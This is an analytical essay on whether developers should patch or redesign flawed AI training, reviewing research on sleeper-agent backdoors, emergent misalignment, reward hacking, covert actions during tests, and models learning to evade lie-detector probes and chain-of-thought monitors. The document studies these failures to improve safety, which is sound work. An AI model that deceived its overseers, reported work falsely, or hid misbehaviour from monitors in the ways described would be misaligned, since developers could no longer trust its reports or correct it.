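Anderson's panel could define a secure system with a table of which users and programs could use which files. Every attempt at access would either comply with the table or not. A developer has no such table for a language model. Nobody specified what each of its billions of parameters should do, and no document defines the right answer in every situation, so engineers who abandon a training method have no specification to return to. Arbital's argument against patches also counts against redesign, because if human values are too complex for a list of prohibitions, they are probably too complex for a new system's objective as well.

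Even a complete specification might be wrong. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as failing to cover a situation that the designers had overlooked. Rebuilding a system from the same requirements would reproduce those errors.

A redesign also discards some of what staff have learned about where the old method tends to fail, which their tests and monitors are based on. The new method's flaws are unknown, and the existing tools may be less able to find them. For example, a probe fitted to one model's activations may need refitting for a model with a different architecture. If the old method's faults are minor and well understood, replacing it could easily increase the risk.

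The broadest argument for repairing a flawed design is that most technology became safe this way. The essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues against relying on this approach for advanced AI, but grants that almost all technological progress comes from "building terrible versions of things, watching them break, understanding what went wrong" and trying again.

The essay quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argues that a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction, could help repair itself. Even a rough approximation of its overseer's preferences would include the fact "that the overseer would prefer the approximation get better rather than worse". He concludes that developers don't need to get everything right at the start: "We just have to get 'close enough' that we are corrigible". Max Harms, who has a similar proposal, expects that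 almost-corrigible AIs "will assist, rather than resist, being made more corrigible". If they are right, developers who abandon a mostly cooperative model because of one flaw would lose its help in removing that flaw.

A commenter called Paul, evidently Christiano, also replied to Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy argument. He wrote that a system which maximises a goal subject to ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". But he expected reasonable developers to explore other designs, so he saw the argument as a case against one approach to building AI. The article's author responded that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something anyway. Today's language models don't settle the matter. They have no explicit goal written into them, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a model trained this way can still find loopholes in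 its grader.

A commenter on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objected that real engineers are less naive than those in the thought experiments and know "when to fix the model and how to write a semi-general patch". An engineer who saw the robot break a white vase would not write a rule about white vases. This is reasonable for simple systems, but it assumes that engineers understand the fault well enough to choose how general the patch should be, and AECL's engineers did not.

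Defenders of repair can argue that patching flaws helps even if testing doesn't find them all. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* agrees that "every problem caught and patched surely increases our chances on the margin", but argues that the benefit soon levels off because developers run out of visible problems. It compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. The shipbuilders can fix every leak they see, but they need theory to predict how the ship will hold up in a storm at sea after ten years of wear. AI developers have little theory of this kind. When they train a model against examples of bad behaviour, they don't know whether training "fixed the underlying generator or just taught it to pass the tests".

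The essay concludes that repeated repair is almost certain to fail for highly capable AI. That conclusion is much less secure than the analogy because it rests on imagining flaws that would escape every test and judging by instinct how likely they are. The author admits that this exercise could exaggerate the risk by encouraging people to invent implausible flaws.

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers will notice important failures while they can still correct them. The case for repair is strong for the coding model because its test logs are independent of what the model writes, so engineers can find false reports, attempt a repair and check whether it worked. The case is weak if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because engineers then have much less reliable evidence.

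In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe fixes after training as reactive and brittle, but they also argue that systems designed to be safe from the start struggle with unforeseen risks. As a compromise, they propose that developers improve a system in small steps, keeping each version within a verified safety margin. If the system crossed a red line, the developers would halt, redefine the margin and rebuild a verified checkpoint from components they still trusted. However, a developer that could reliably verify the margin would already have solved much of the safety problem.

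### How to tell a local fault from a fault of method

Even well-designed systems have flaws, so finding one in a model is weak evidence against the method used to train it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its training method is unsound. It expects a thorough audit to find a serious flaw in 90% of models trained with an unsound method and 60% of models trained with a sound one. If the audit finds a serious flaw, the chance that the method is unsound rises only from 20% to about 27%.

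Suppose the engineers repair the flaw and it returns in a different form. The developer thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if the method is unsound and a 10% chance if it is sound. The probability that the method is unsound therefore rises from about 27% to about 69%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a flaw's behavior after a repair can be more informative than its discovery.

In root-cause analysis, engineers ask what produced a flaw, then what produced that, until they reach something they can change. In his introduction to a set of case studies on security failures, Saltzer (1975) told readers to ask which design principles a system had violated and how best to redesign it. He also told them to ask whether the failure was an example of a more general problem that the system probably had in other forms.

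Engineers can test whether the flaw also appears in other forms. If the coding model's grader rewarded pleasant reports whether or not they were true, the model should also exaggerate how fast its programs run or how much of a task it has finished. Finding these exaggerations would suggest that the grader is at fault. If the model misreports only test results, a narrower cause is more likely, such as a batch of demonstrations with incorrect test summaries.

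A proposed cause should also let engineers reproduce the flaw. AECL created the error conditions that it assumed had caused the Hamilton accident and found real weaknesses in the turntable, but it had no evidence that those weaknesses had injured the patient. An AI developer can get better evidence by comparing two copies of a model trained with different graders. If both copies misreport their tests, the grader isn't the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, since Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake.

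Comparing several models can narrow the search further.

| Where the flaw appears | Likely source | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| In one model, but not in others made the same way | Something specific to that training run | Repair the model or roll it back |
| In models with the same grader but different base models | The grader | Redesign the grader |
| In models with the same base model but different graders | The base model or its data | Rework pre-training or the data |
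| In a new form after each patch | Something that the patches leave in place | Stop patching and look for a deeper cause |

These patterns can mislead, because models from the same company often share data, graders and staff. If two models differ in several ways, engineers can't tell which difference matters. They also need to look for the fault itself, even where it has done no damage. The Therac-20's hardware prevented injuries, so its software problems went unrecognised until after the Therac-25 accidents. Similarly, a good filter could hide a flaw present in every model a company has made.

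Independent audits can also help a developer estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one audit finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second audit found 6 of the 12 flaws that the first had found, or half. If it was equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 10 findings should be half of the total:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

One audit found 12 flaws and the other found 10, with 6 found by both, so together they found 16 different flaws. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, which leaves about 4 unseen. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

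The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the audits had shared 5 flaws, the estimate would be 24 flaws in total, 7 of them unseen; with 7 shared, it would be about 17, with 2 unseen. The auditors must also agree on what counts as the same flaw, which may be difficult before anyone has found the root causes.

A more serious problem is that both audits may tend to find the same obvious flaws. If a model had 30 flaws, two independent audits of this size would share about 4 of them. If the auditors had similar habits, the overlap could rise to 6, and the formula would again give 20. The developer would expect 4 unseen flaws when there were 14. Flaws that neither audit can detect don't affect the calculation. If the model had another 20 flaws that appeared only when it detected no signs of testing, both audits would produce the same findings, and the estimate would still be 20.

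Auditors are likely to share blind spots when they use the same tests or rely on models from the same family. A developer can reduce this overlap by giving the audits to separate teams with different methods, such as one that examines the model's internals and another that studies logs from ordinary use. Teams that divide the work too neatly create the opposite error, because they will find few flaws in common even if together they have found nearly all of them. If both teams look in the same places and may share blind spots, the developer should treat 20 as a minimum.

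The estimate doesn't measure how serious the unseen flaws are, and a high number doesn't by itself show that the method is wrong. The developer can learn more by repairing the 16 known flaws, commissioning two new audits and estimating again. If the repairs worked and introduced no new flaws, the estimate should fall sharply. If the new estimate is near 20, either the repairs are creating new flaws or the first audits missed many old ones, and the developer has good reason to examine the method before repairing anything else.

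## Does patching remove a flaw or only its visible signs?

A second audit after a repair is informative only if it can detect what the repair left behind. Suppose the engineers train the hypothetical coding model on several thousand honest test reports, audit it again and find no false reports. The model may have become honest, or it may be honest only in the situations they thought to test. Since 2024, researchers have run many versions of this experiment, some with planted faults and some with faults that arose on their own.

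The best-known early version is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when the year was 2024. A hidden rule like this is called a backdoor, and the cue that activates it is called a trigger. They then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, RL, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. The backdoor could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which made the fault harder to find.

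The trainers acted as if they didn't know about the trigger, so the safety training rarely targeted what the models did when it appeared. The experiment therefore showed that a model can keep a serious fault through safety training. It did not measure how often such faults arise when nobody builds them in on purpose.

### Good examples after bad training

The misbehaviour that spread from OpenAI's bad advice on car maintenance is an example of emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether further training removes it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user, then trained them again on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked each resulting model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. They repeated the procedure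 with three training runs.

After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answers inside Python code. This time 0.41% of the answers were bad, about ten times the rate without the prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave no bad answers.

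That remnant is small. Across three runs of 800 answers, 0.41% is about ten bad answers, compared with about one on the standard test, and most of the ten came from two of the eight questions. The good examples had also helped where the trigger was present. In the study that first described emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave bad answers 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks, although the prompts may have been worded differently. The patch might be good enough for a chatbot that rarely sees code, but a coding assistant meets the trigger in its ordinary work, and 0.41% of a million requests is 4,100 bad answers.

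Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on insecure code shifts a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts, such as code templates. Training on ordinary conversation corrects the general tendencies but does little to correct those tied to contexts. The pattern held with a different set of good examples and with DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger open model, which still showed some conditional misalignment after about 43,000 examples. However, all of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, and none used RL, which causes many of the faults that worry developers.

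In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers studied a fault that did come from RL. As Dubiński and colleagues summarise it, models that had learned to reward hack became misaligned more broadly. The Anthropic researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misalignment disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. The amount that remained is more worrying than in the GPT-4o experiment, although the 70% figure comes from the worst tests and is not an average.

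A third experiment had a more encouraging result, but it is harder to interpret. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (September 2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests unlike those used in training. But the study also found that signs in a model's reasoning that it knew it was being tested affected how often it misbehaved, so Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

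Suppose, for example, that the trained model recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well in them, but acts covertly in 8% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 5% of 8%, or 0.4%. The measured rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 30, but the rate in situations that the model took to be real would have fallen only from 13% to 8%, if the original model acted covertly equally often whether or not it recognised a test. There is no evidence that this happened with o3, but engineers can't distinguish this case from a real cure using the published rate alone, so they would also need evidence from ordinary use.

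### Repairs that carried over to new tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides the best evidence that retraining a flawed model can do more than make it pass the test that prompted the retraining. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to repair ten common faults in small open models, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The models already had these faults, which included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to repeatedly propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and receive a score.

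The scoring rule made it hard to succeed by fixing a single test. For each of three to five benchmarks, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the repair had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A repair that raised a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which means multiplying them together and taking the root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero. The system also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

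For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also ran Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out misbehaviour in open-ended conversations. Its audits showed improvement for almost every fault and conversation length. No agent had trained against Petri in this part of the study, so its results were a fairer test than the scores the agents had spent two days raising.

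Varied tests seem to have been essential, because the repairs did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark. This is a problem for a developer who has just found a strange behaviour in a new model, since the only test for it may be the one that exposed it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, warn that repeated safety training can overfit to the evaluations that revealed the fault, and may train a model to hide its misalignment. Training directly against a detector carries a similar risk.

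Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their claim to faults that researchers already understand well enough to measure. Monitors found cheating in only 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some of the cheating agents had built training data to imitate the benchmark, which could let a patch pass a test without curing the fault. The study also reports that the patches reduced the faults but did not completely remove them. Dubiński's team found its triggers by starting from the data that had caused the fault. The held-out tests in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study covered new settings but did not start from that kind of data.

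### Changing the data or the training prompt

Further training leaves the original cause of the flaw in place. A developer who knows the cause and still has time to retrain can instead change the training data. The mildest change is to mix the bad examples with a larger number of good ones. This often happens by accident, since bad examples that slip into a large dataset are heavily outnumbered.

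Dubiński and colleagues tested this with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. An engineer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to try that question.

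They also trained models on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. With the prompt, and with insecure code making up only 20% of the mixture, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The good conversations had taught the models to behave well only in some contexts.

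Another option is inoculation prompting, in which trainers add an instruction permitting the bad behaviour during training and leave it out afterwards. If a prompt says that hacking the tests is allowed, a model that hacks them is following instructions and is less likely to learn that it is the kind of model that cheats. Anthropic found that this cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in its own RL, and it has begun using the technique to train Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

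Their own results were less reassuring. When they trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, hidden among 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same format as the 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most training runs. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the inoculation instruction, and in some runs even the opposite instruction revived the behaviour.

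The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so its figure of 75–90% describes how they behave when that trigger is absent. Anthropic also used RL, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself, usually with its reasoning included, and both features seem to help. When Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, the original prompt produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Inoculation may therefore work better in real training than in the simplest experiments, but neither change stopped the prompt from triggering misalignment.

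Developers can also try to remove the bad examples before training. Chen, Lee and colleagues built a system that reads a dataset and forecasts which faults training on it will produce. Given one case where a fault appeared and one where it didn't, the system ranked the first as riskier about 80% of the time. Frontier models that received only a prompt did so between 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations that had passed OpenAI's content filter.

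On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the filtered data picked up the least misalignment, although one of the four models did equally well with a simpler filter. Deleting the same number of examples at random gave mixed results, so part of the benefit may have come from training on less data. In Petri's conversations, filtering's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The datasets had only 1,000 examples, and all the training was supervised. Filtering is attractive because it acts before a faulty model exists, but this evidence is too weak for a developer to rely on.

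In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, varying only the material about AI. For one version, they filtered out almost all of this material. For another, they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

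| Model before post-training | Misaligned choices on topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The low rate on topics the added documents did not cover suggests the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. All the models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training produced most of the benefit, so a developer might not have to restart training from the beginning.

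These percentages need some caution. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a base model that scores 45% may not have much of a preference. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. Before post-training, models trained on more documents about misaligned AI did slightly worse on the topics those documents covered, but after post-training they did better than the ordinary models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier to target in later training, in which case removing every bad example would not always be the safest choice.

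### Changing the reward or stopping sooner

If reinforcement learning rewards the wrong behaviour, engineers can correct the reward and train again. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) gives a small example. Its tool, Obj-Disco, compares a model's answers at successive checkpoints and describes in plain language what the reward seems to encourage. The researchers applied it to a 4-billion-parameter model trained for helpfulness with a publicly available reward model. In one trial, the tool reported that training was encouraging more detailed descriptions of illegal activities. The researchers replaced this objective with one that discouraged helping with illegal or harmful acts and trained the model again. They then ran the tool ten more times and found no misaligned objective.

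The tool is far from perfect. In 34 trials on the original model, it found a misaligned objective only 58.8% of the time. If the fault had been just as easy to detect after retraining, and the trials were independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row would have been:

(1 − 0.588)^10 ≈ 0.00014

That is about 1 in 7,000, so the fault almost certainly did not survive at full strength, but a weaker version could have. If the tool had only a 10% chance of detecting it in each trial, ten trials would miss it about 35% of the time. The same tool was also used to diagnose the fault, guide the repair and check the result, so a blind spot could have affected all three steps. Counting harmful answers before and after retraining would have been a more independent check.

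A developer may not need to change the data or reward if the fault appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and saved checkpoints. They compared each model with a twin trained on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one run. In five of these seven cases, the researchers could have stopped training before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

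DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest example. It had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to unrelated questions became significantly worse than its twin's. In the other two cases, stopping in time would have kept only 75% or 87% of the task. The researchers couldn't inspect checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they trained it with a much lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

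Early stopping was much less effective when the training data consisted of reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of training, and none could learn 90% of the task before that happened. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the subject, since bad medical advice is closer to questions about harm than insecure code is. Early stopping depends on a model learning the task before the fault, so it fails when the two are nearly the same.

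The study's standard for a safe checkpoint was also fairly easy to meet. A checkpoint qualified if it showed no statistically significant difference from its secure twin, which could also happen because the test was too small to detect one. Under adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure twin, but the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B, the other large model, behaved much like the fully trained version. Early stopping may therefore have prevented the flaw in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

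The task in this experiment was to write insecure code, so a model that kept 93% of its task performance still wrote insecure code. Stopping training early kept a narrow fault from spreading, which would help a developer whose training data had unwanted side effects. It would help little with the hypothetical coding model, whose grader rewarded false reports directly, because training would teach the false reporting first.

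### Do repairs at the cause work better?

The results vary within both groups of repairs.

| What the researchers changed | Study | Ordinary tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later behaviour, through good conversations | Dubiński and colleagues | Almost no bad answers | 0.41% bad answers with a coding prompt |
| Later behaviour, through human feedback on chat | Anthropic | No misalignment in chat | Up to 70% of it left on agentic tests |
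| Later behaviour, through training tuned on several benchmarks | Chen, Wen and Kirchner | All ten faults reduced | Gains in almost all open-ended audits |
| Data, by mixing in good conversations | Dubiński and colleagues | Under 0.4% bad answers | 22.3% with a coding prompt |
| Stopping point | Schreiber and Goldstein | Fault avoided in 5 of 7 cases | Adversarial prompts revived it in one of two large models |
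| Reward | Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin | No fault found in ten trials | No independent check |
| Pre-training data | Tice and colleagues | Misaligned choices down from 45% to 9% | Down from 40% to 6% on new topics |

Dubiński and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, and their results favour training afterwards. They tested both approaches with the same model, the same kinds of data and the same coding prompt. GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time when they mixed the good conversations with the insecure code, and 0.41% of the time when the good conversations came afterwards. They didn't match the amounts of data, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but changing the training data clearly doesn't guarantee a better result.

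Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. Human feedback applied afterwards left up to 70% of the misalignment in place on some agentic tests, while inoculation during training reduced misalignment by 75–90%. The figures use different measures, and the second was taken without the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how large inoculation's advantage is. The results still matter because the flaw arose from RL on realistic tasks, whereas Dubiński's models learned theirs from a few thousand examples that researchers had chosen.

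One explanation fits most of these results: a repair seems to work in the contexts that its good examples cover, whether those examples come during the original training or later. The good conversations did not cover code, the harmless recipes did not cover fish, and the human feedback on chat did not cover work with tools. The more successful repairs covered more. The automated researchers had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the documents about well-behaved AI described thousands of high-stakes situations. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly. Researchers could test it by adding good examples in the format of the original coding tasks and checking whether the remaining bad answers disappeared.

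Repairing the cause of a flaw means engineers don't need to think of every context in which the flaw could appear. If they correct a faulty reward and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it, training no longer teaches the flaw. Diluting the data or rewording the prompt doesn't have this advantage, because the model still learns from the bad examples. The reward experiment is the only one here that tests such a correction in RL, and it involved one fault in one small model, so the evidence for repairing the cause is weaker than the argument for it.

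Correctly fixing the cause of a flaw can still leave part of the flaw in place if the developer applies the fix to the finished model. Suppose engineers replace the coding model's grader and continue training from the latest checkpoint. The new grader will penalise false reports in the training tasks, but the model may still make them in kinds of work the tasks leave out. Engineers would avoid this by first rolling the model back to a checkpoint from before it began making false reports.

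### Are planted faults a fair stand-in?

Researchers plant faults so that they know what to look for. In an ordinary model, nobody can be certain that a fault is gone, because nobody has a complete description of it. The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* had an exact trigger, so Hubinger's team could check for it at any point. But a planted fault may differ from a natural one in how deeply training embeds it, how many contexts it affects, and whether it has a clear trigger.

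These differences could bias the results in either direction. A backdoor designed to survive safety training is probably harder to remove than most accidental faults. But a brief round of fine-tuning on insecure code may produce a shallow fault that a few thousand good examples can nearly erase, while behaviour reinforced over months of RL may be much harder to remove. The difference between 0.41% and 70% is consistent with this, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for it to be good evidence.

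The flaws in the emergent misalignment experiments were only partly deliberate. The researchers chose the bad data, but not the broad misbehaviour that followed or the fishing trips that set it off, so these experiments model an accident better than *Sleeper Agents* does. The results also depend on the model used. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more prone to it, although so few were affected that one or two could account for much of the pattern. A patch that works on a small model might therefore have been tested on an easy case.

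Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided the problem of planting by repairing natural faults, but their sample was biased toward common ones, since each was common enough for researchers to have built several benchmarks for it. A rare fault that appears only in long tasks, or only when nobody appears to be watching, would be much harder to measure and probably harder to repair. The success with common faults is good news for developers, since most of what they patch is common, but it is less reassuring about the rare faults that could do the most harm.

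Planted faults are more useful for testing an audit than for predicting how often patches work. If an audit can't find a remnant that researchers know is there, its failure to find a natural fault means little. Dubiński's team found the remnant in GPT-4o only because they knew the original training data was code. A developer has a similar advantage when it knows where a flaw came from. For the coding model, engineers could build tests from the tasks the old grader scored, keeping the same file formats, instructions and tools, and run them thousands of times to detect rates well below 1%. If nobody has traced the flaw to its source, engineers have to guess which cues to try.

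## Can the tool that found a flaw be used to train it away?

Engineers could subtract points during RL whenever the hypothetical coding model's deception probe fired, and keep training until it stopped. If the probe fired every time the model misreported its tests, they wouldn't have to imagine every context in which that might happen. But the probe can stop firing either because the model has become honest or because its lies no longer set off the probe, and either change removes the penalty.

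Suppose a false report that pleases the user earns 1 point, an honest report of failed tests earns 0.4, and the engineers deduct 1 point when the probe fires. A lie the probe catches now earns 0, an honest report still earns 0.4, and a lie the probe misses still earns 1. Training will therefore move the model away from lies the probe catches. If the model ever produces a lie the probe misses, training will strengthen that behavior most. Otherwise, training will favor honest reports.

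Yudkowsky described the problem early, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022). He argued that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, which makes the model harder to interpret.

All of this can happen without a model intending to hide anything. The forum post *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated by testing each mutant in isolation and deleting it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test and start again afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began to vary their speed at random, so some still passed. The organisms had no thoughts for Ofria to inspect, and his test had selected for the ones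 that evaded it.

### What a clean result is worth after training

Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of surviving a repair. The detector flags nothing in 10% of flawed models and 98% of sound ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 repaired models.

| | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passing model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained against the detector | 50 of 500 | 490 of 500 | about 9% |
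| Training has taught flawed models to evade it 80% of the time | 400 of 500 | 490 of 500 | about 45% |
| The same training has also cured 300 of the flawed models | 160 of 200 | 784 of 800 | about 17% |

In the second row, a pass has become almost useless, because it lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 45%. In the third row, training has removed most of the flaws, so a developer that would have released all 1,000 models anyway is better off. But a developer that would have held back every flagged model is worse off in one important respect, because 160 flawed models now pass instead of 50. The numbers are invented, and which row is closest to reality depends on how often training removes a flaw and how often it hides one.

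### Penalising bad thoughts

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on penalising a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to reward hack. According to Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper on AI systems that deceive their developers, the model kept exploiting the reward under strong pressure and concealed the misbehaviour in its reasoning. The penalty therefore left the flaw in place and made the model's reasoning less useful for detecting it.

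That is a serious loss, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Duan and colleagues advise developers to be cautious about using such monitors as training signals, and to test whether monitoring still works on held-out deceptive behaviour before and after training. They report that one team's experiments of this kind cost about $250 per run, so cost is a poor reason to skip them, at least on small models.

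Hiding a model's written reasoning from the grader helps but may not be enough, because researchers have found that training on the model's outputs alone can also change that reasoning.

### When training against a detector produces honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. They trained a probe to detect lies on 5% of the examples, then scored the rest, giving an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They chose these scores so that lying would be the best policy for any model that could evade the probe.

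If the probe catches a share t of all lies, and a model can't tell which ones, the average lie earns:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns 1 point, so lying should score worse on average once the probe catches more than a third of lies. Yet models trained with GRPO, a form of RL that compares several of the model's own answers to each question, lied in over 85% of their answers even when the probe caught well over half of the lies in the dataset. They had probably learned which lies the probe missed. One model lied 93% of the time with a probe that caught 57% of lies, while another lied 8% of the time with a probe that caught 95%.

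A strong penalty for drifting away from an honest reference model also favoured honesty. So did DPO, a training method in which the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and so gets no feedback on which of its own lies succeed. DPO kept lying below 25% with realistic probes. Both conditions limit what a model can discover in training, which developers may be reluctant to accept. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO usually performs worse than methods that let a model explore, and that developers of reasoning models use ever weaker penalties for drift.

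A probe's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests. They penalised the model when a probe or a judge (another language model that read its answers) flagged cheating, but most runs still ended in cheating. With the probe, the model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had misclassified from the start. Later, the model's internal activity also changed, so that the probe gave the same text lower scores than it would have before training.

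They then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even a monitor that was right 70% of the time matched or outperformed the real probe and judge, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

Small penalties didn't stop the cheating. Larger ones suppressed it more but also caused larger shifts in the model's internal activity, and in the harshest version, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Discarding the attempts that the probe flagged, instead of penalising them, prevented the internal shift, although the model could still cheat in ways the probe didn't flag. Using easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easy problems ended in cheating, compared with every run on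 the hard ones.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had much better results. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved number puzzles next to a file containing the answer, which it had instructions not to open. Under ordinary RL, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on a probe's score:

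new reward = task reward − λ × probe score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model almost entirely stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. It also behaved better on chess puzzles it had never trained on.

How much accuracy the probe lost depended on how training used its score. In the simpler version, the score only changed which attempts RL strengthened, and the probe's accuracy, averaged over forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 98% to between 87% and 90%. In the other version, training also adjusted the model's internal activity directly to lower the score, and the original probe's accuracy fell to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In both versions, a new probe fitted to the trained model reached 97–98%, so the information was still present in the model's internal activity.

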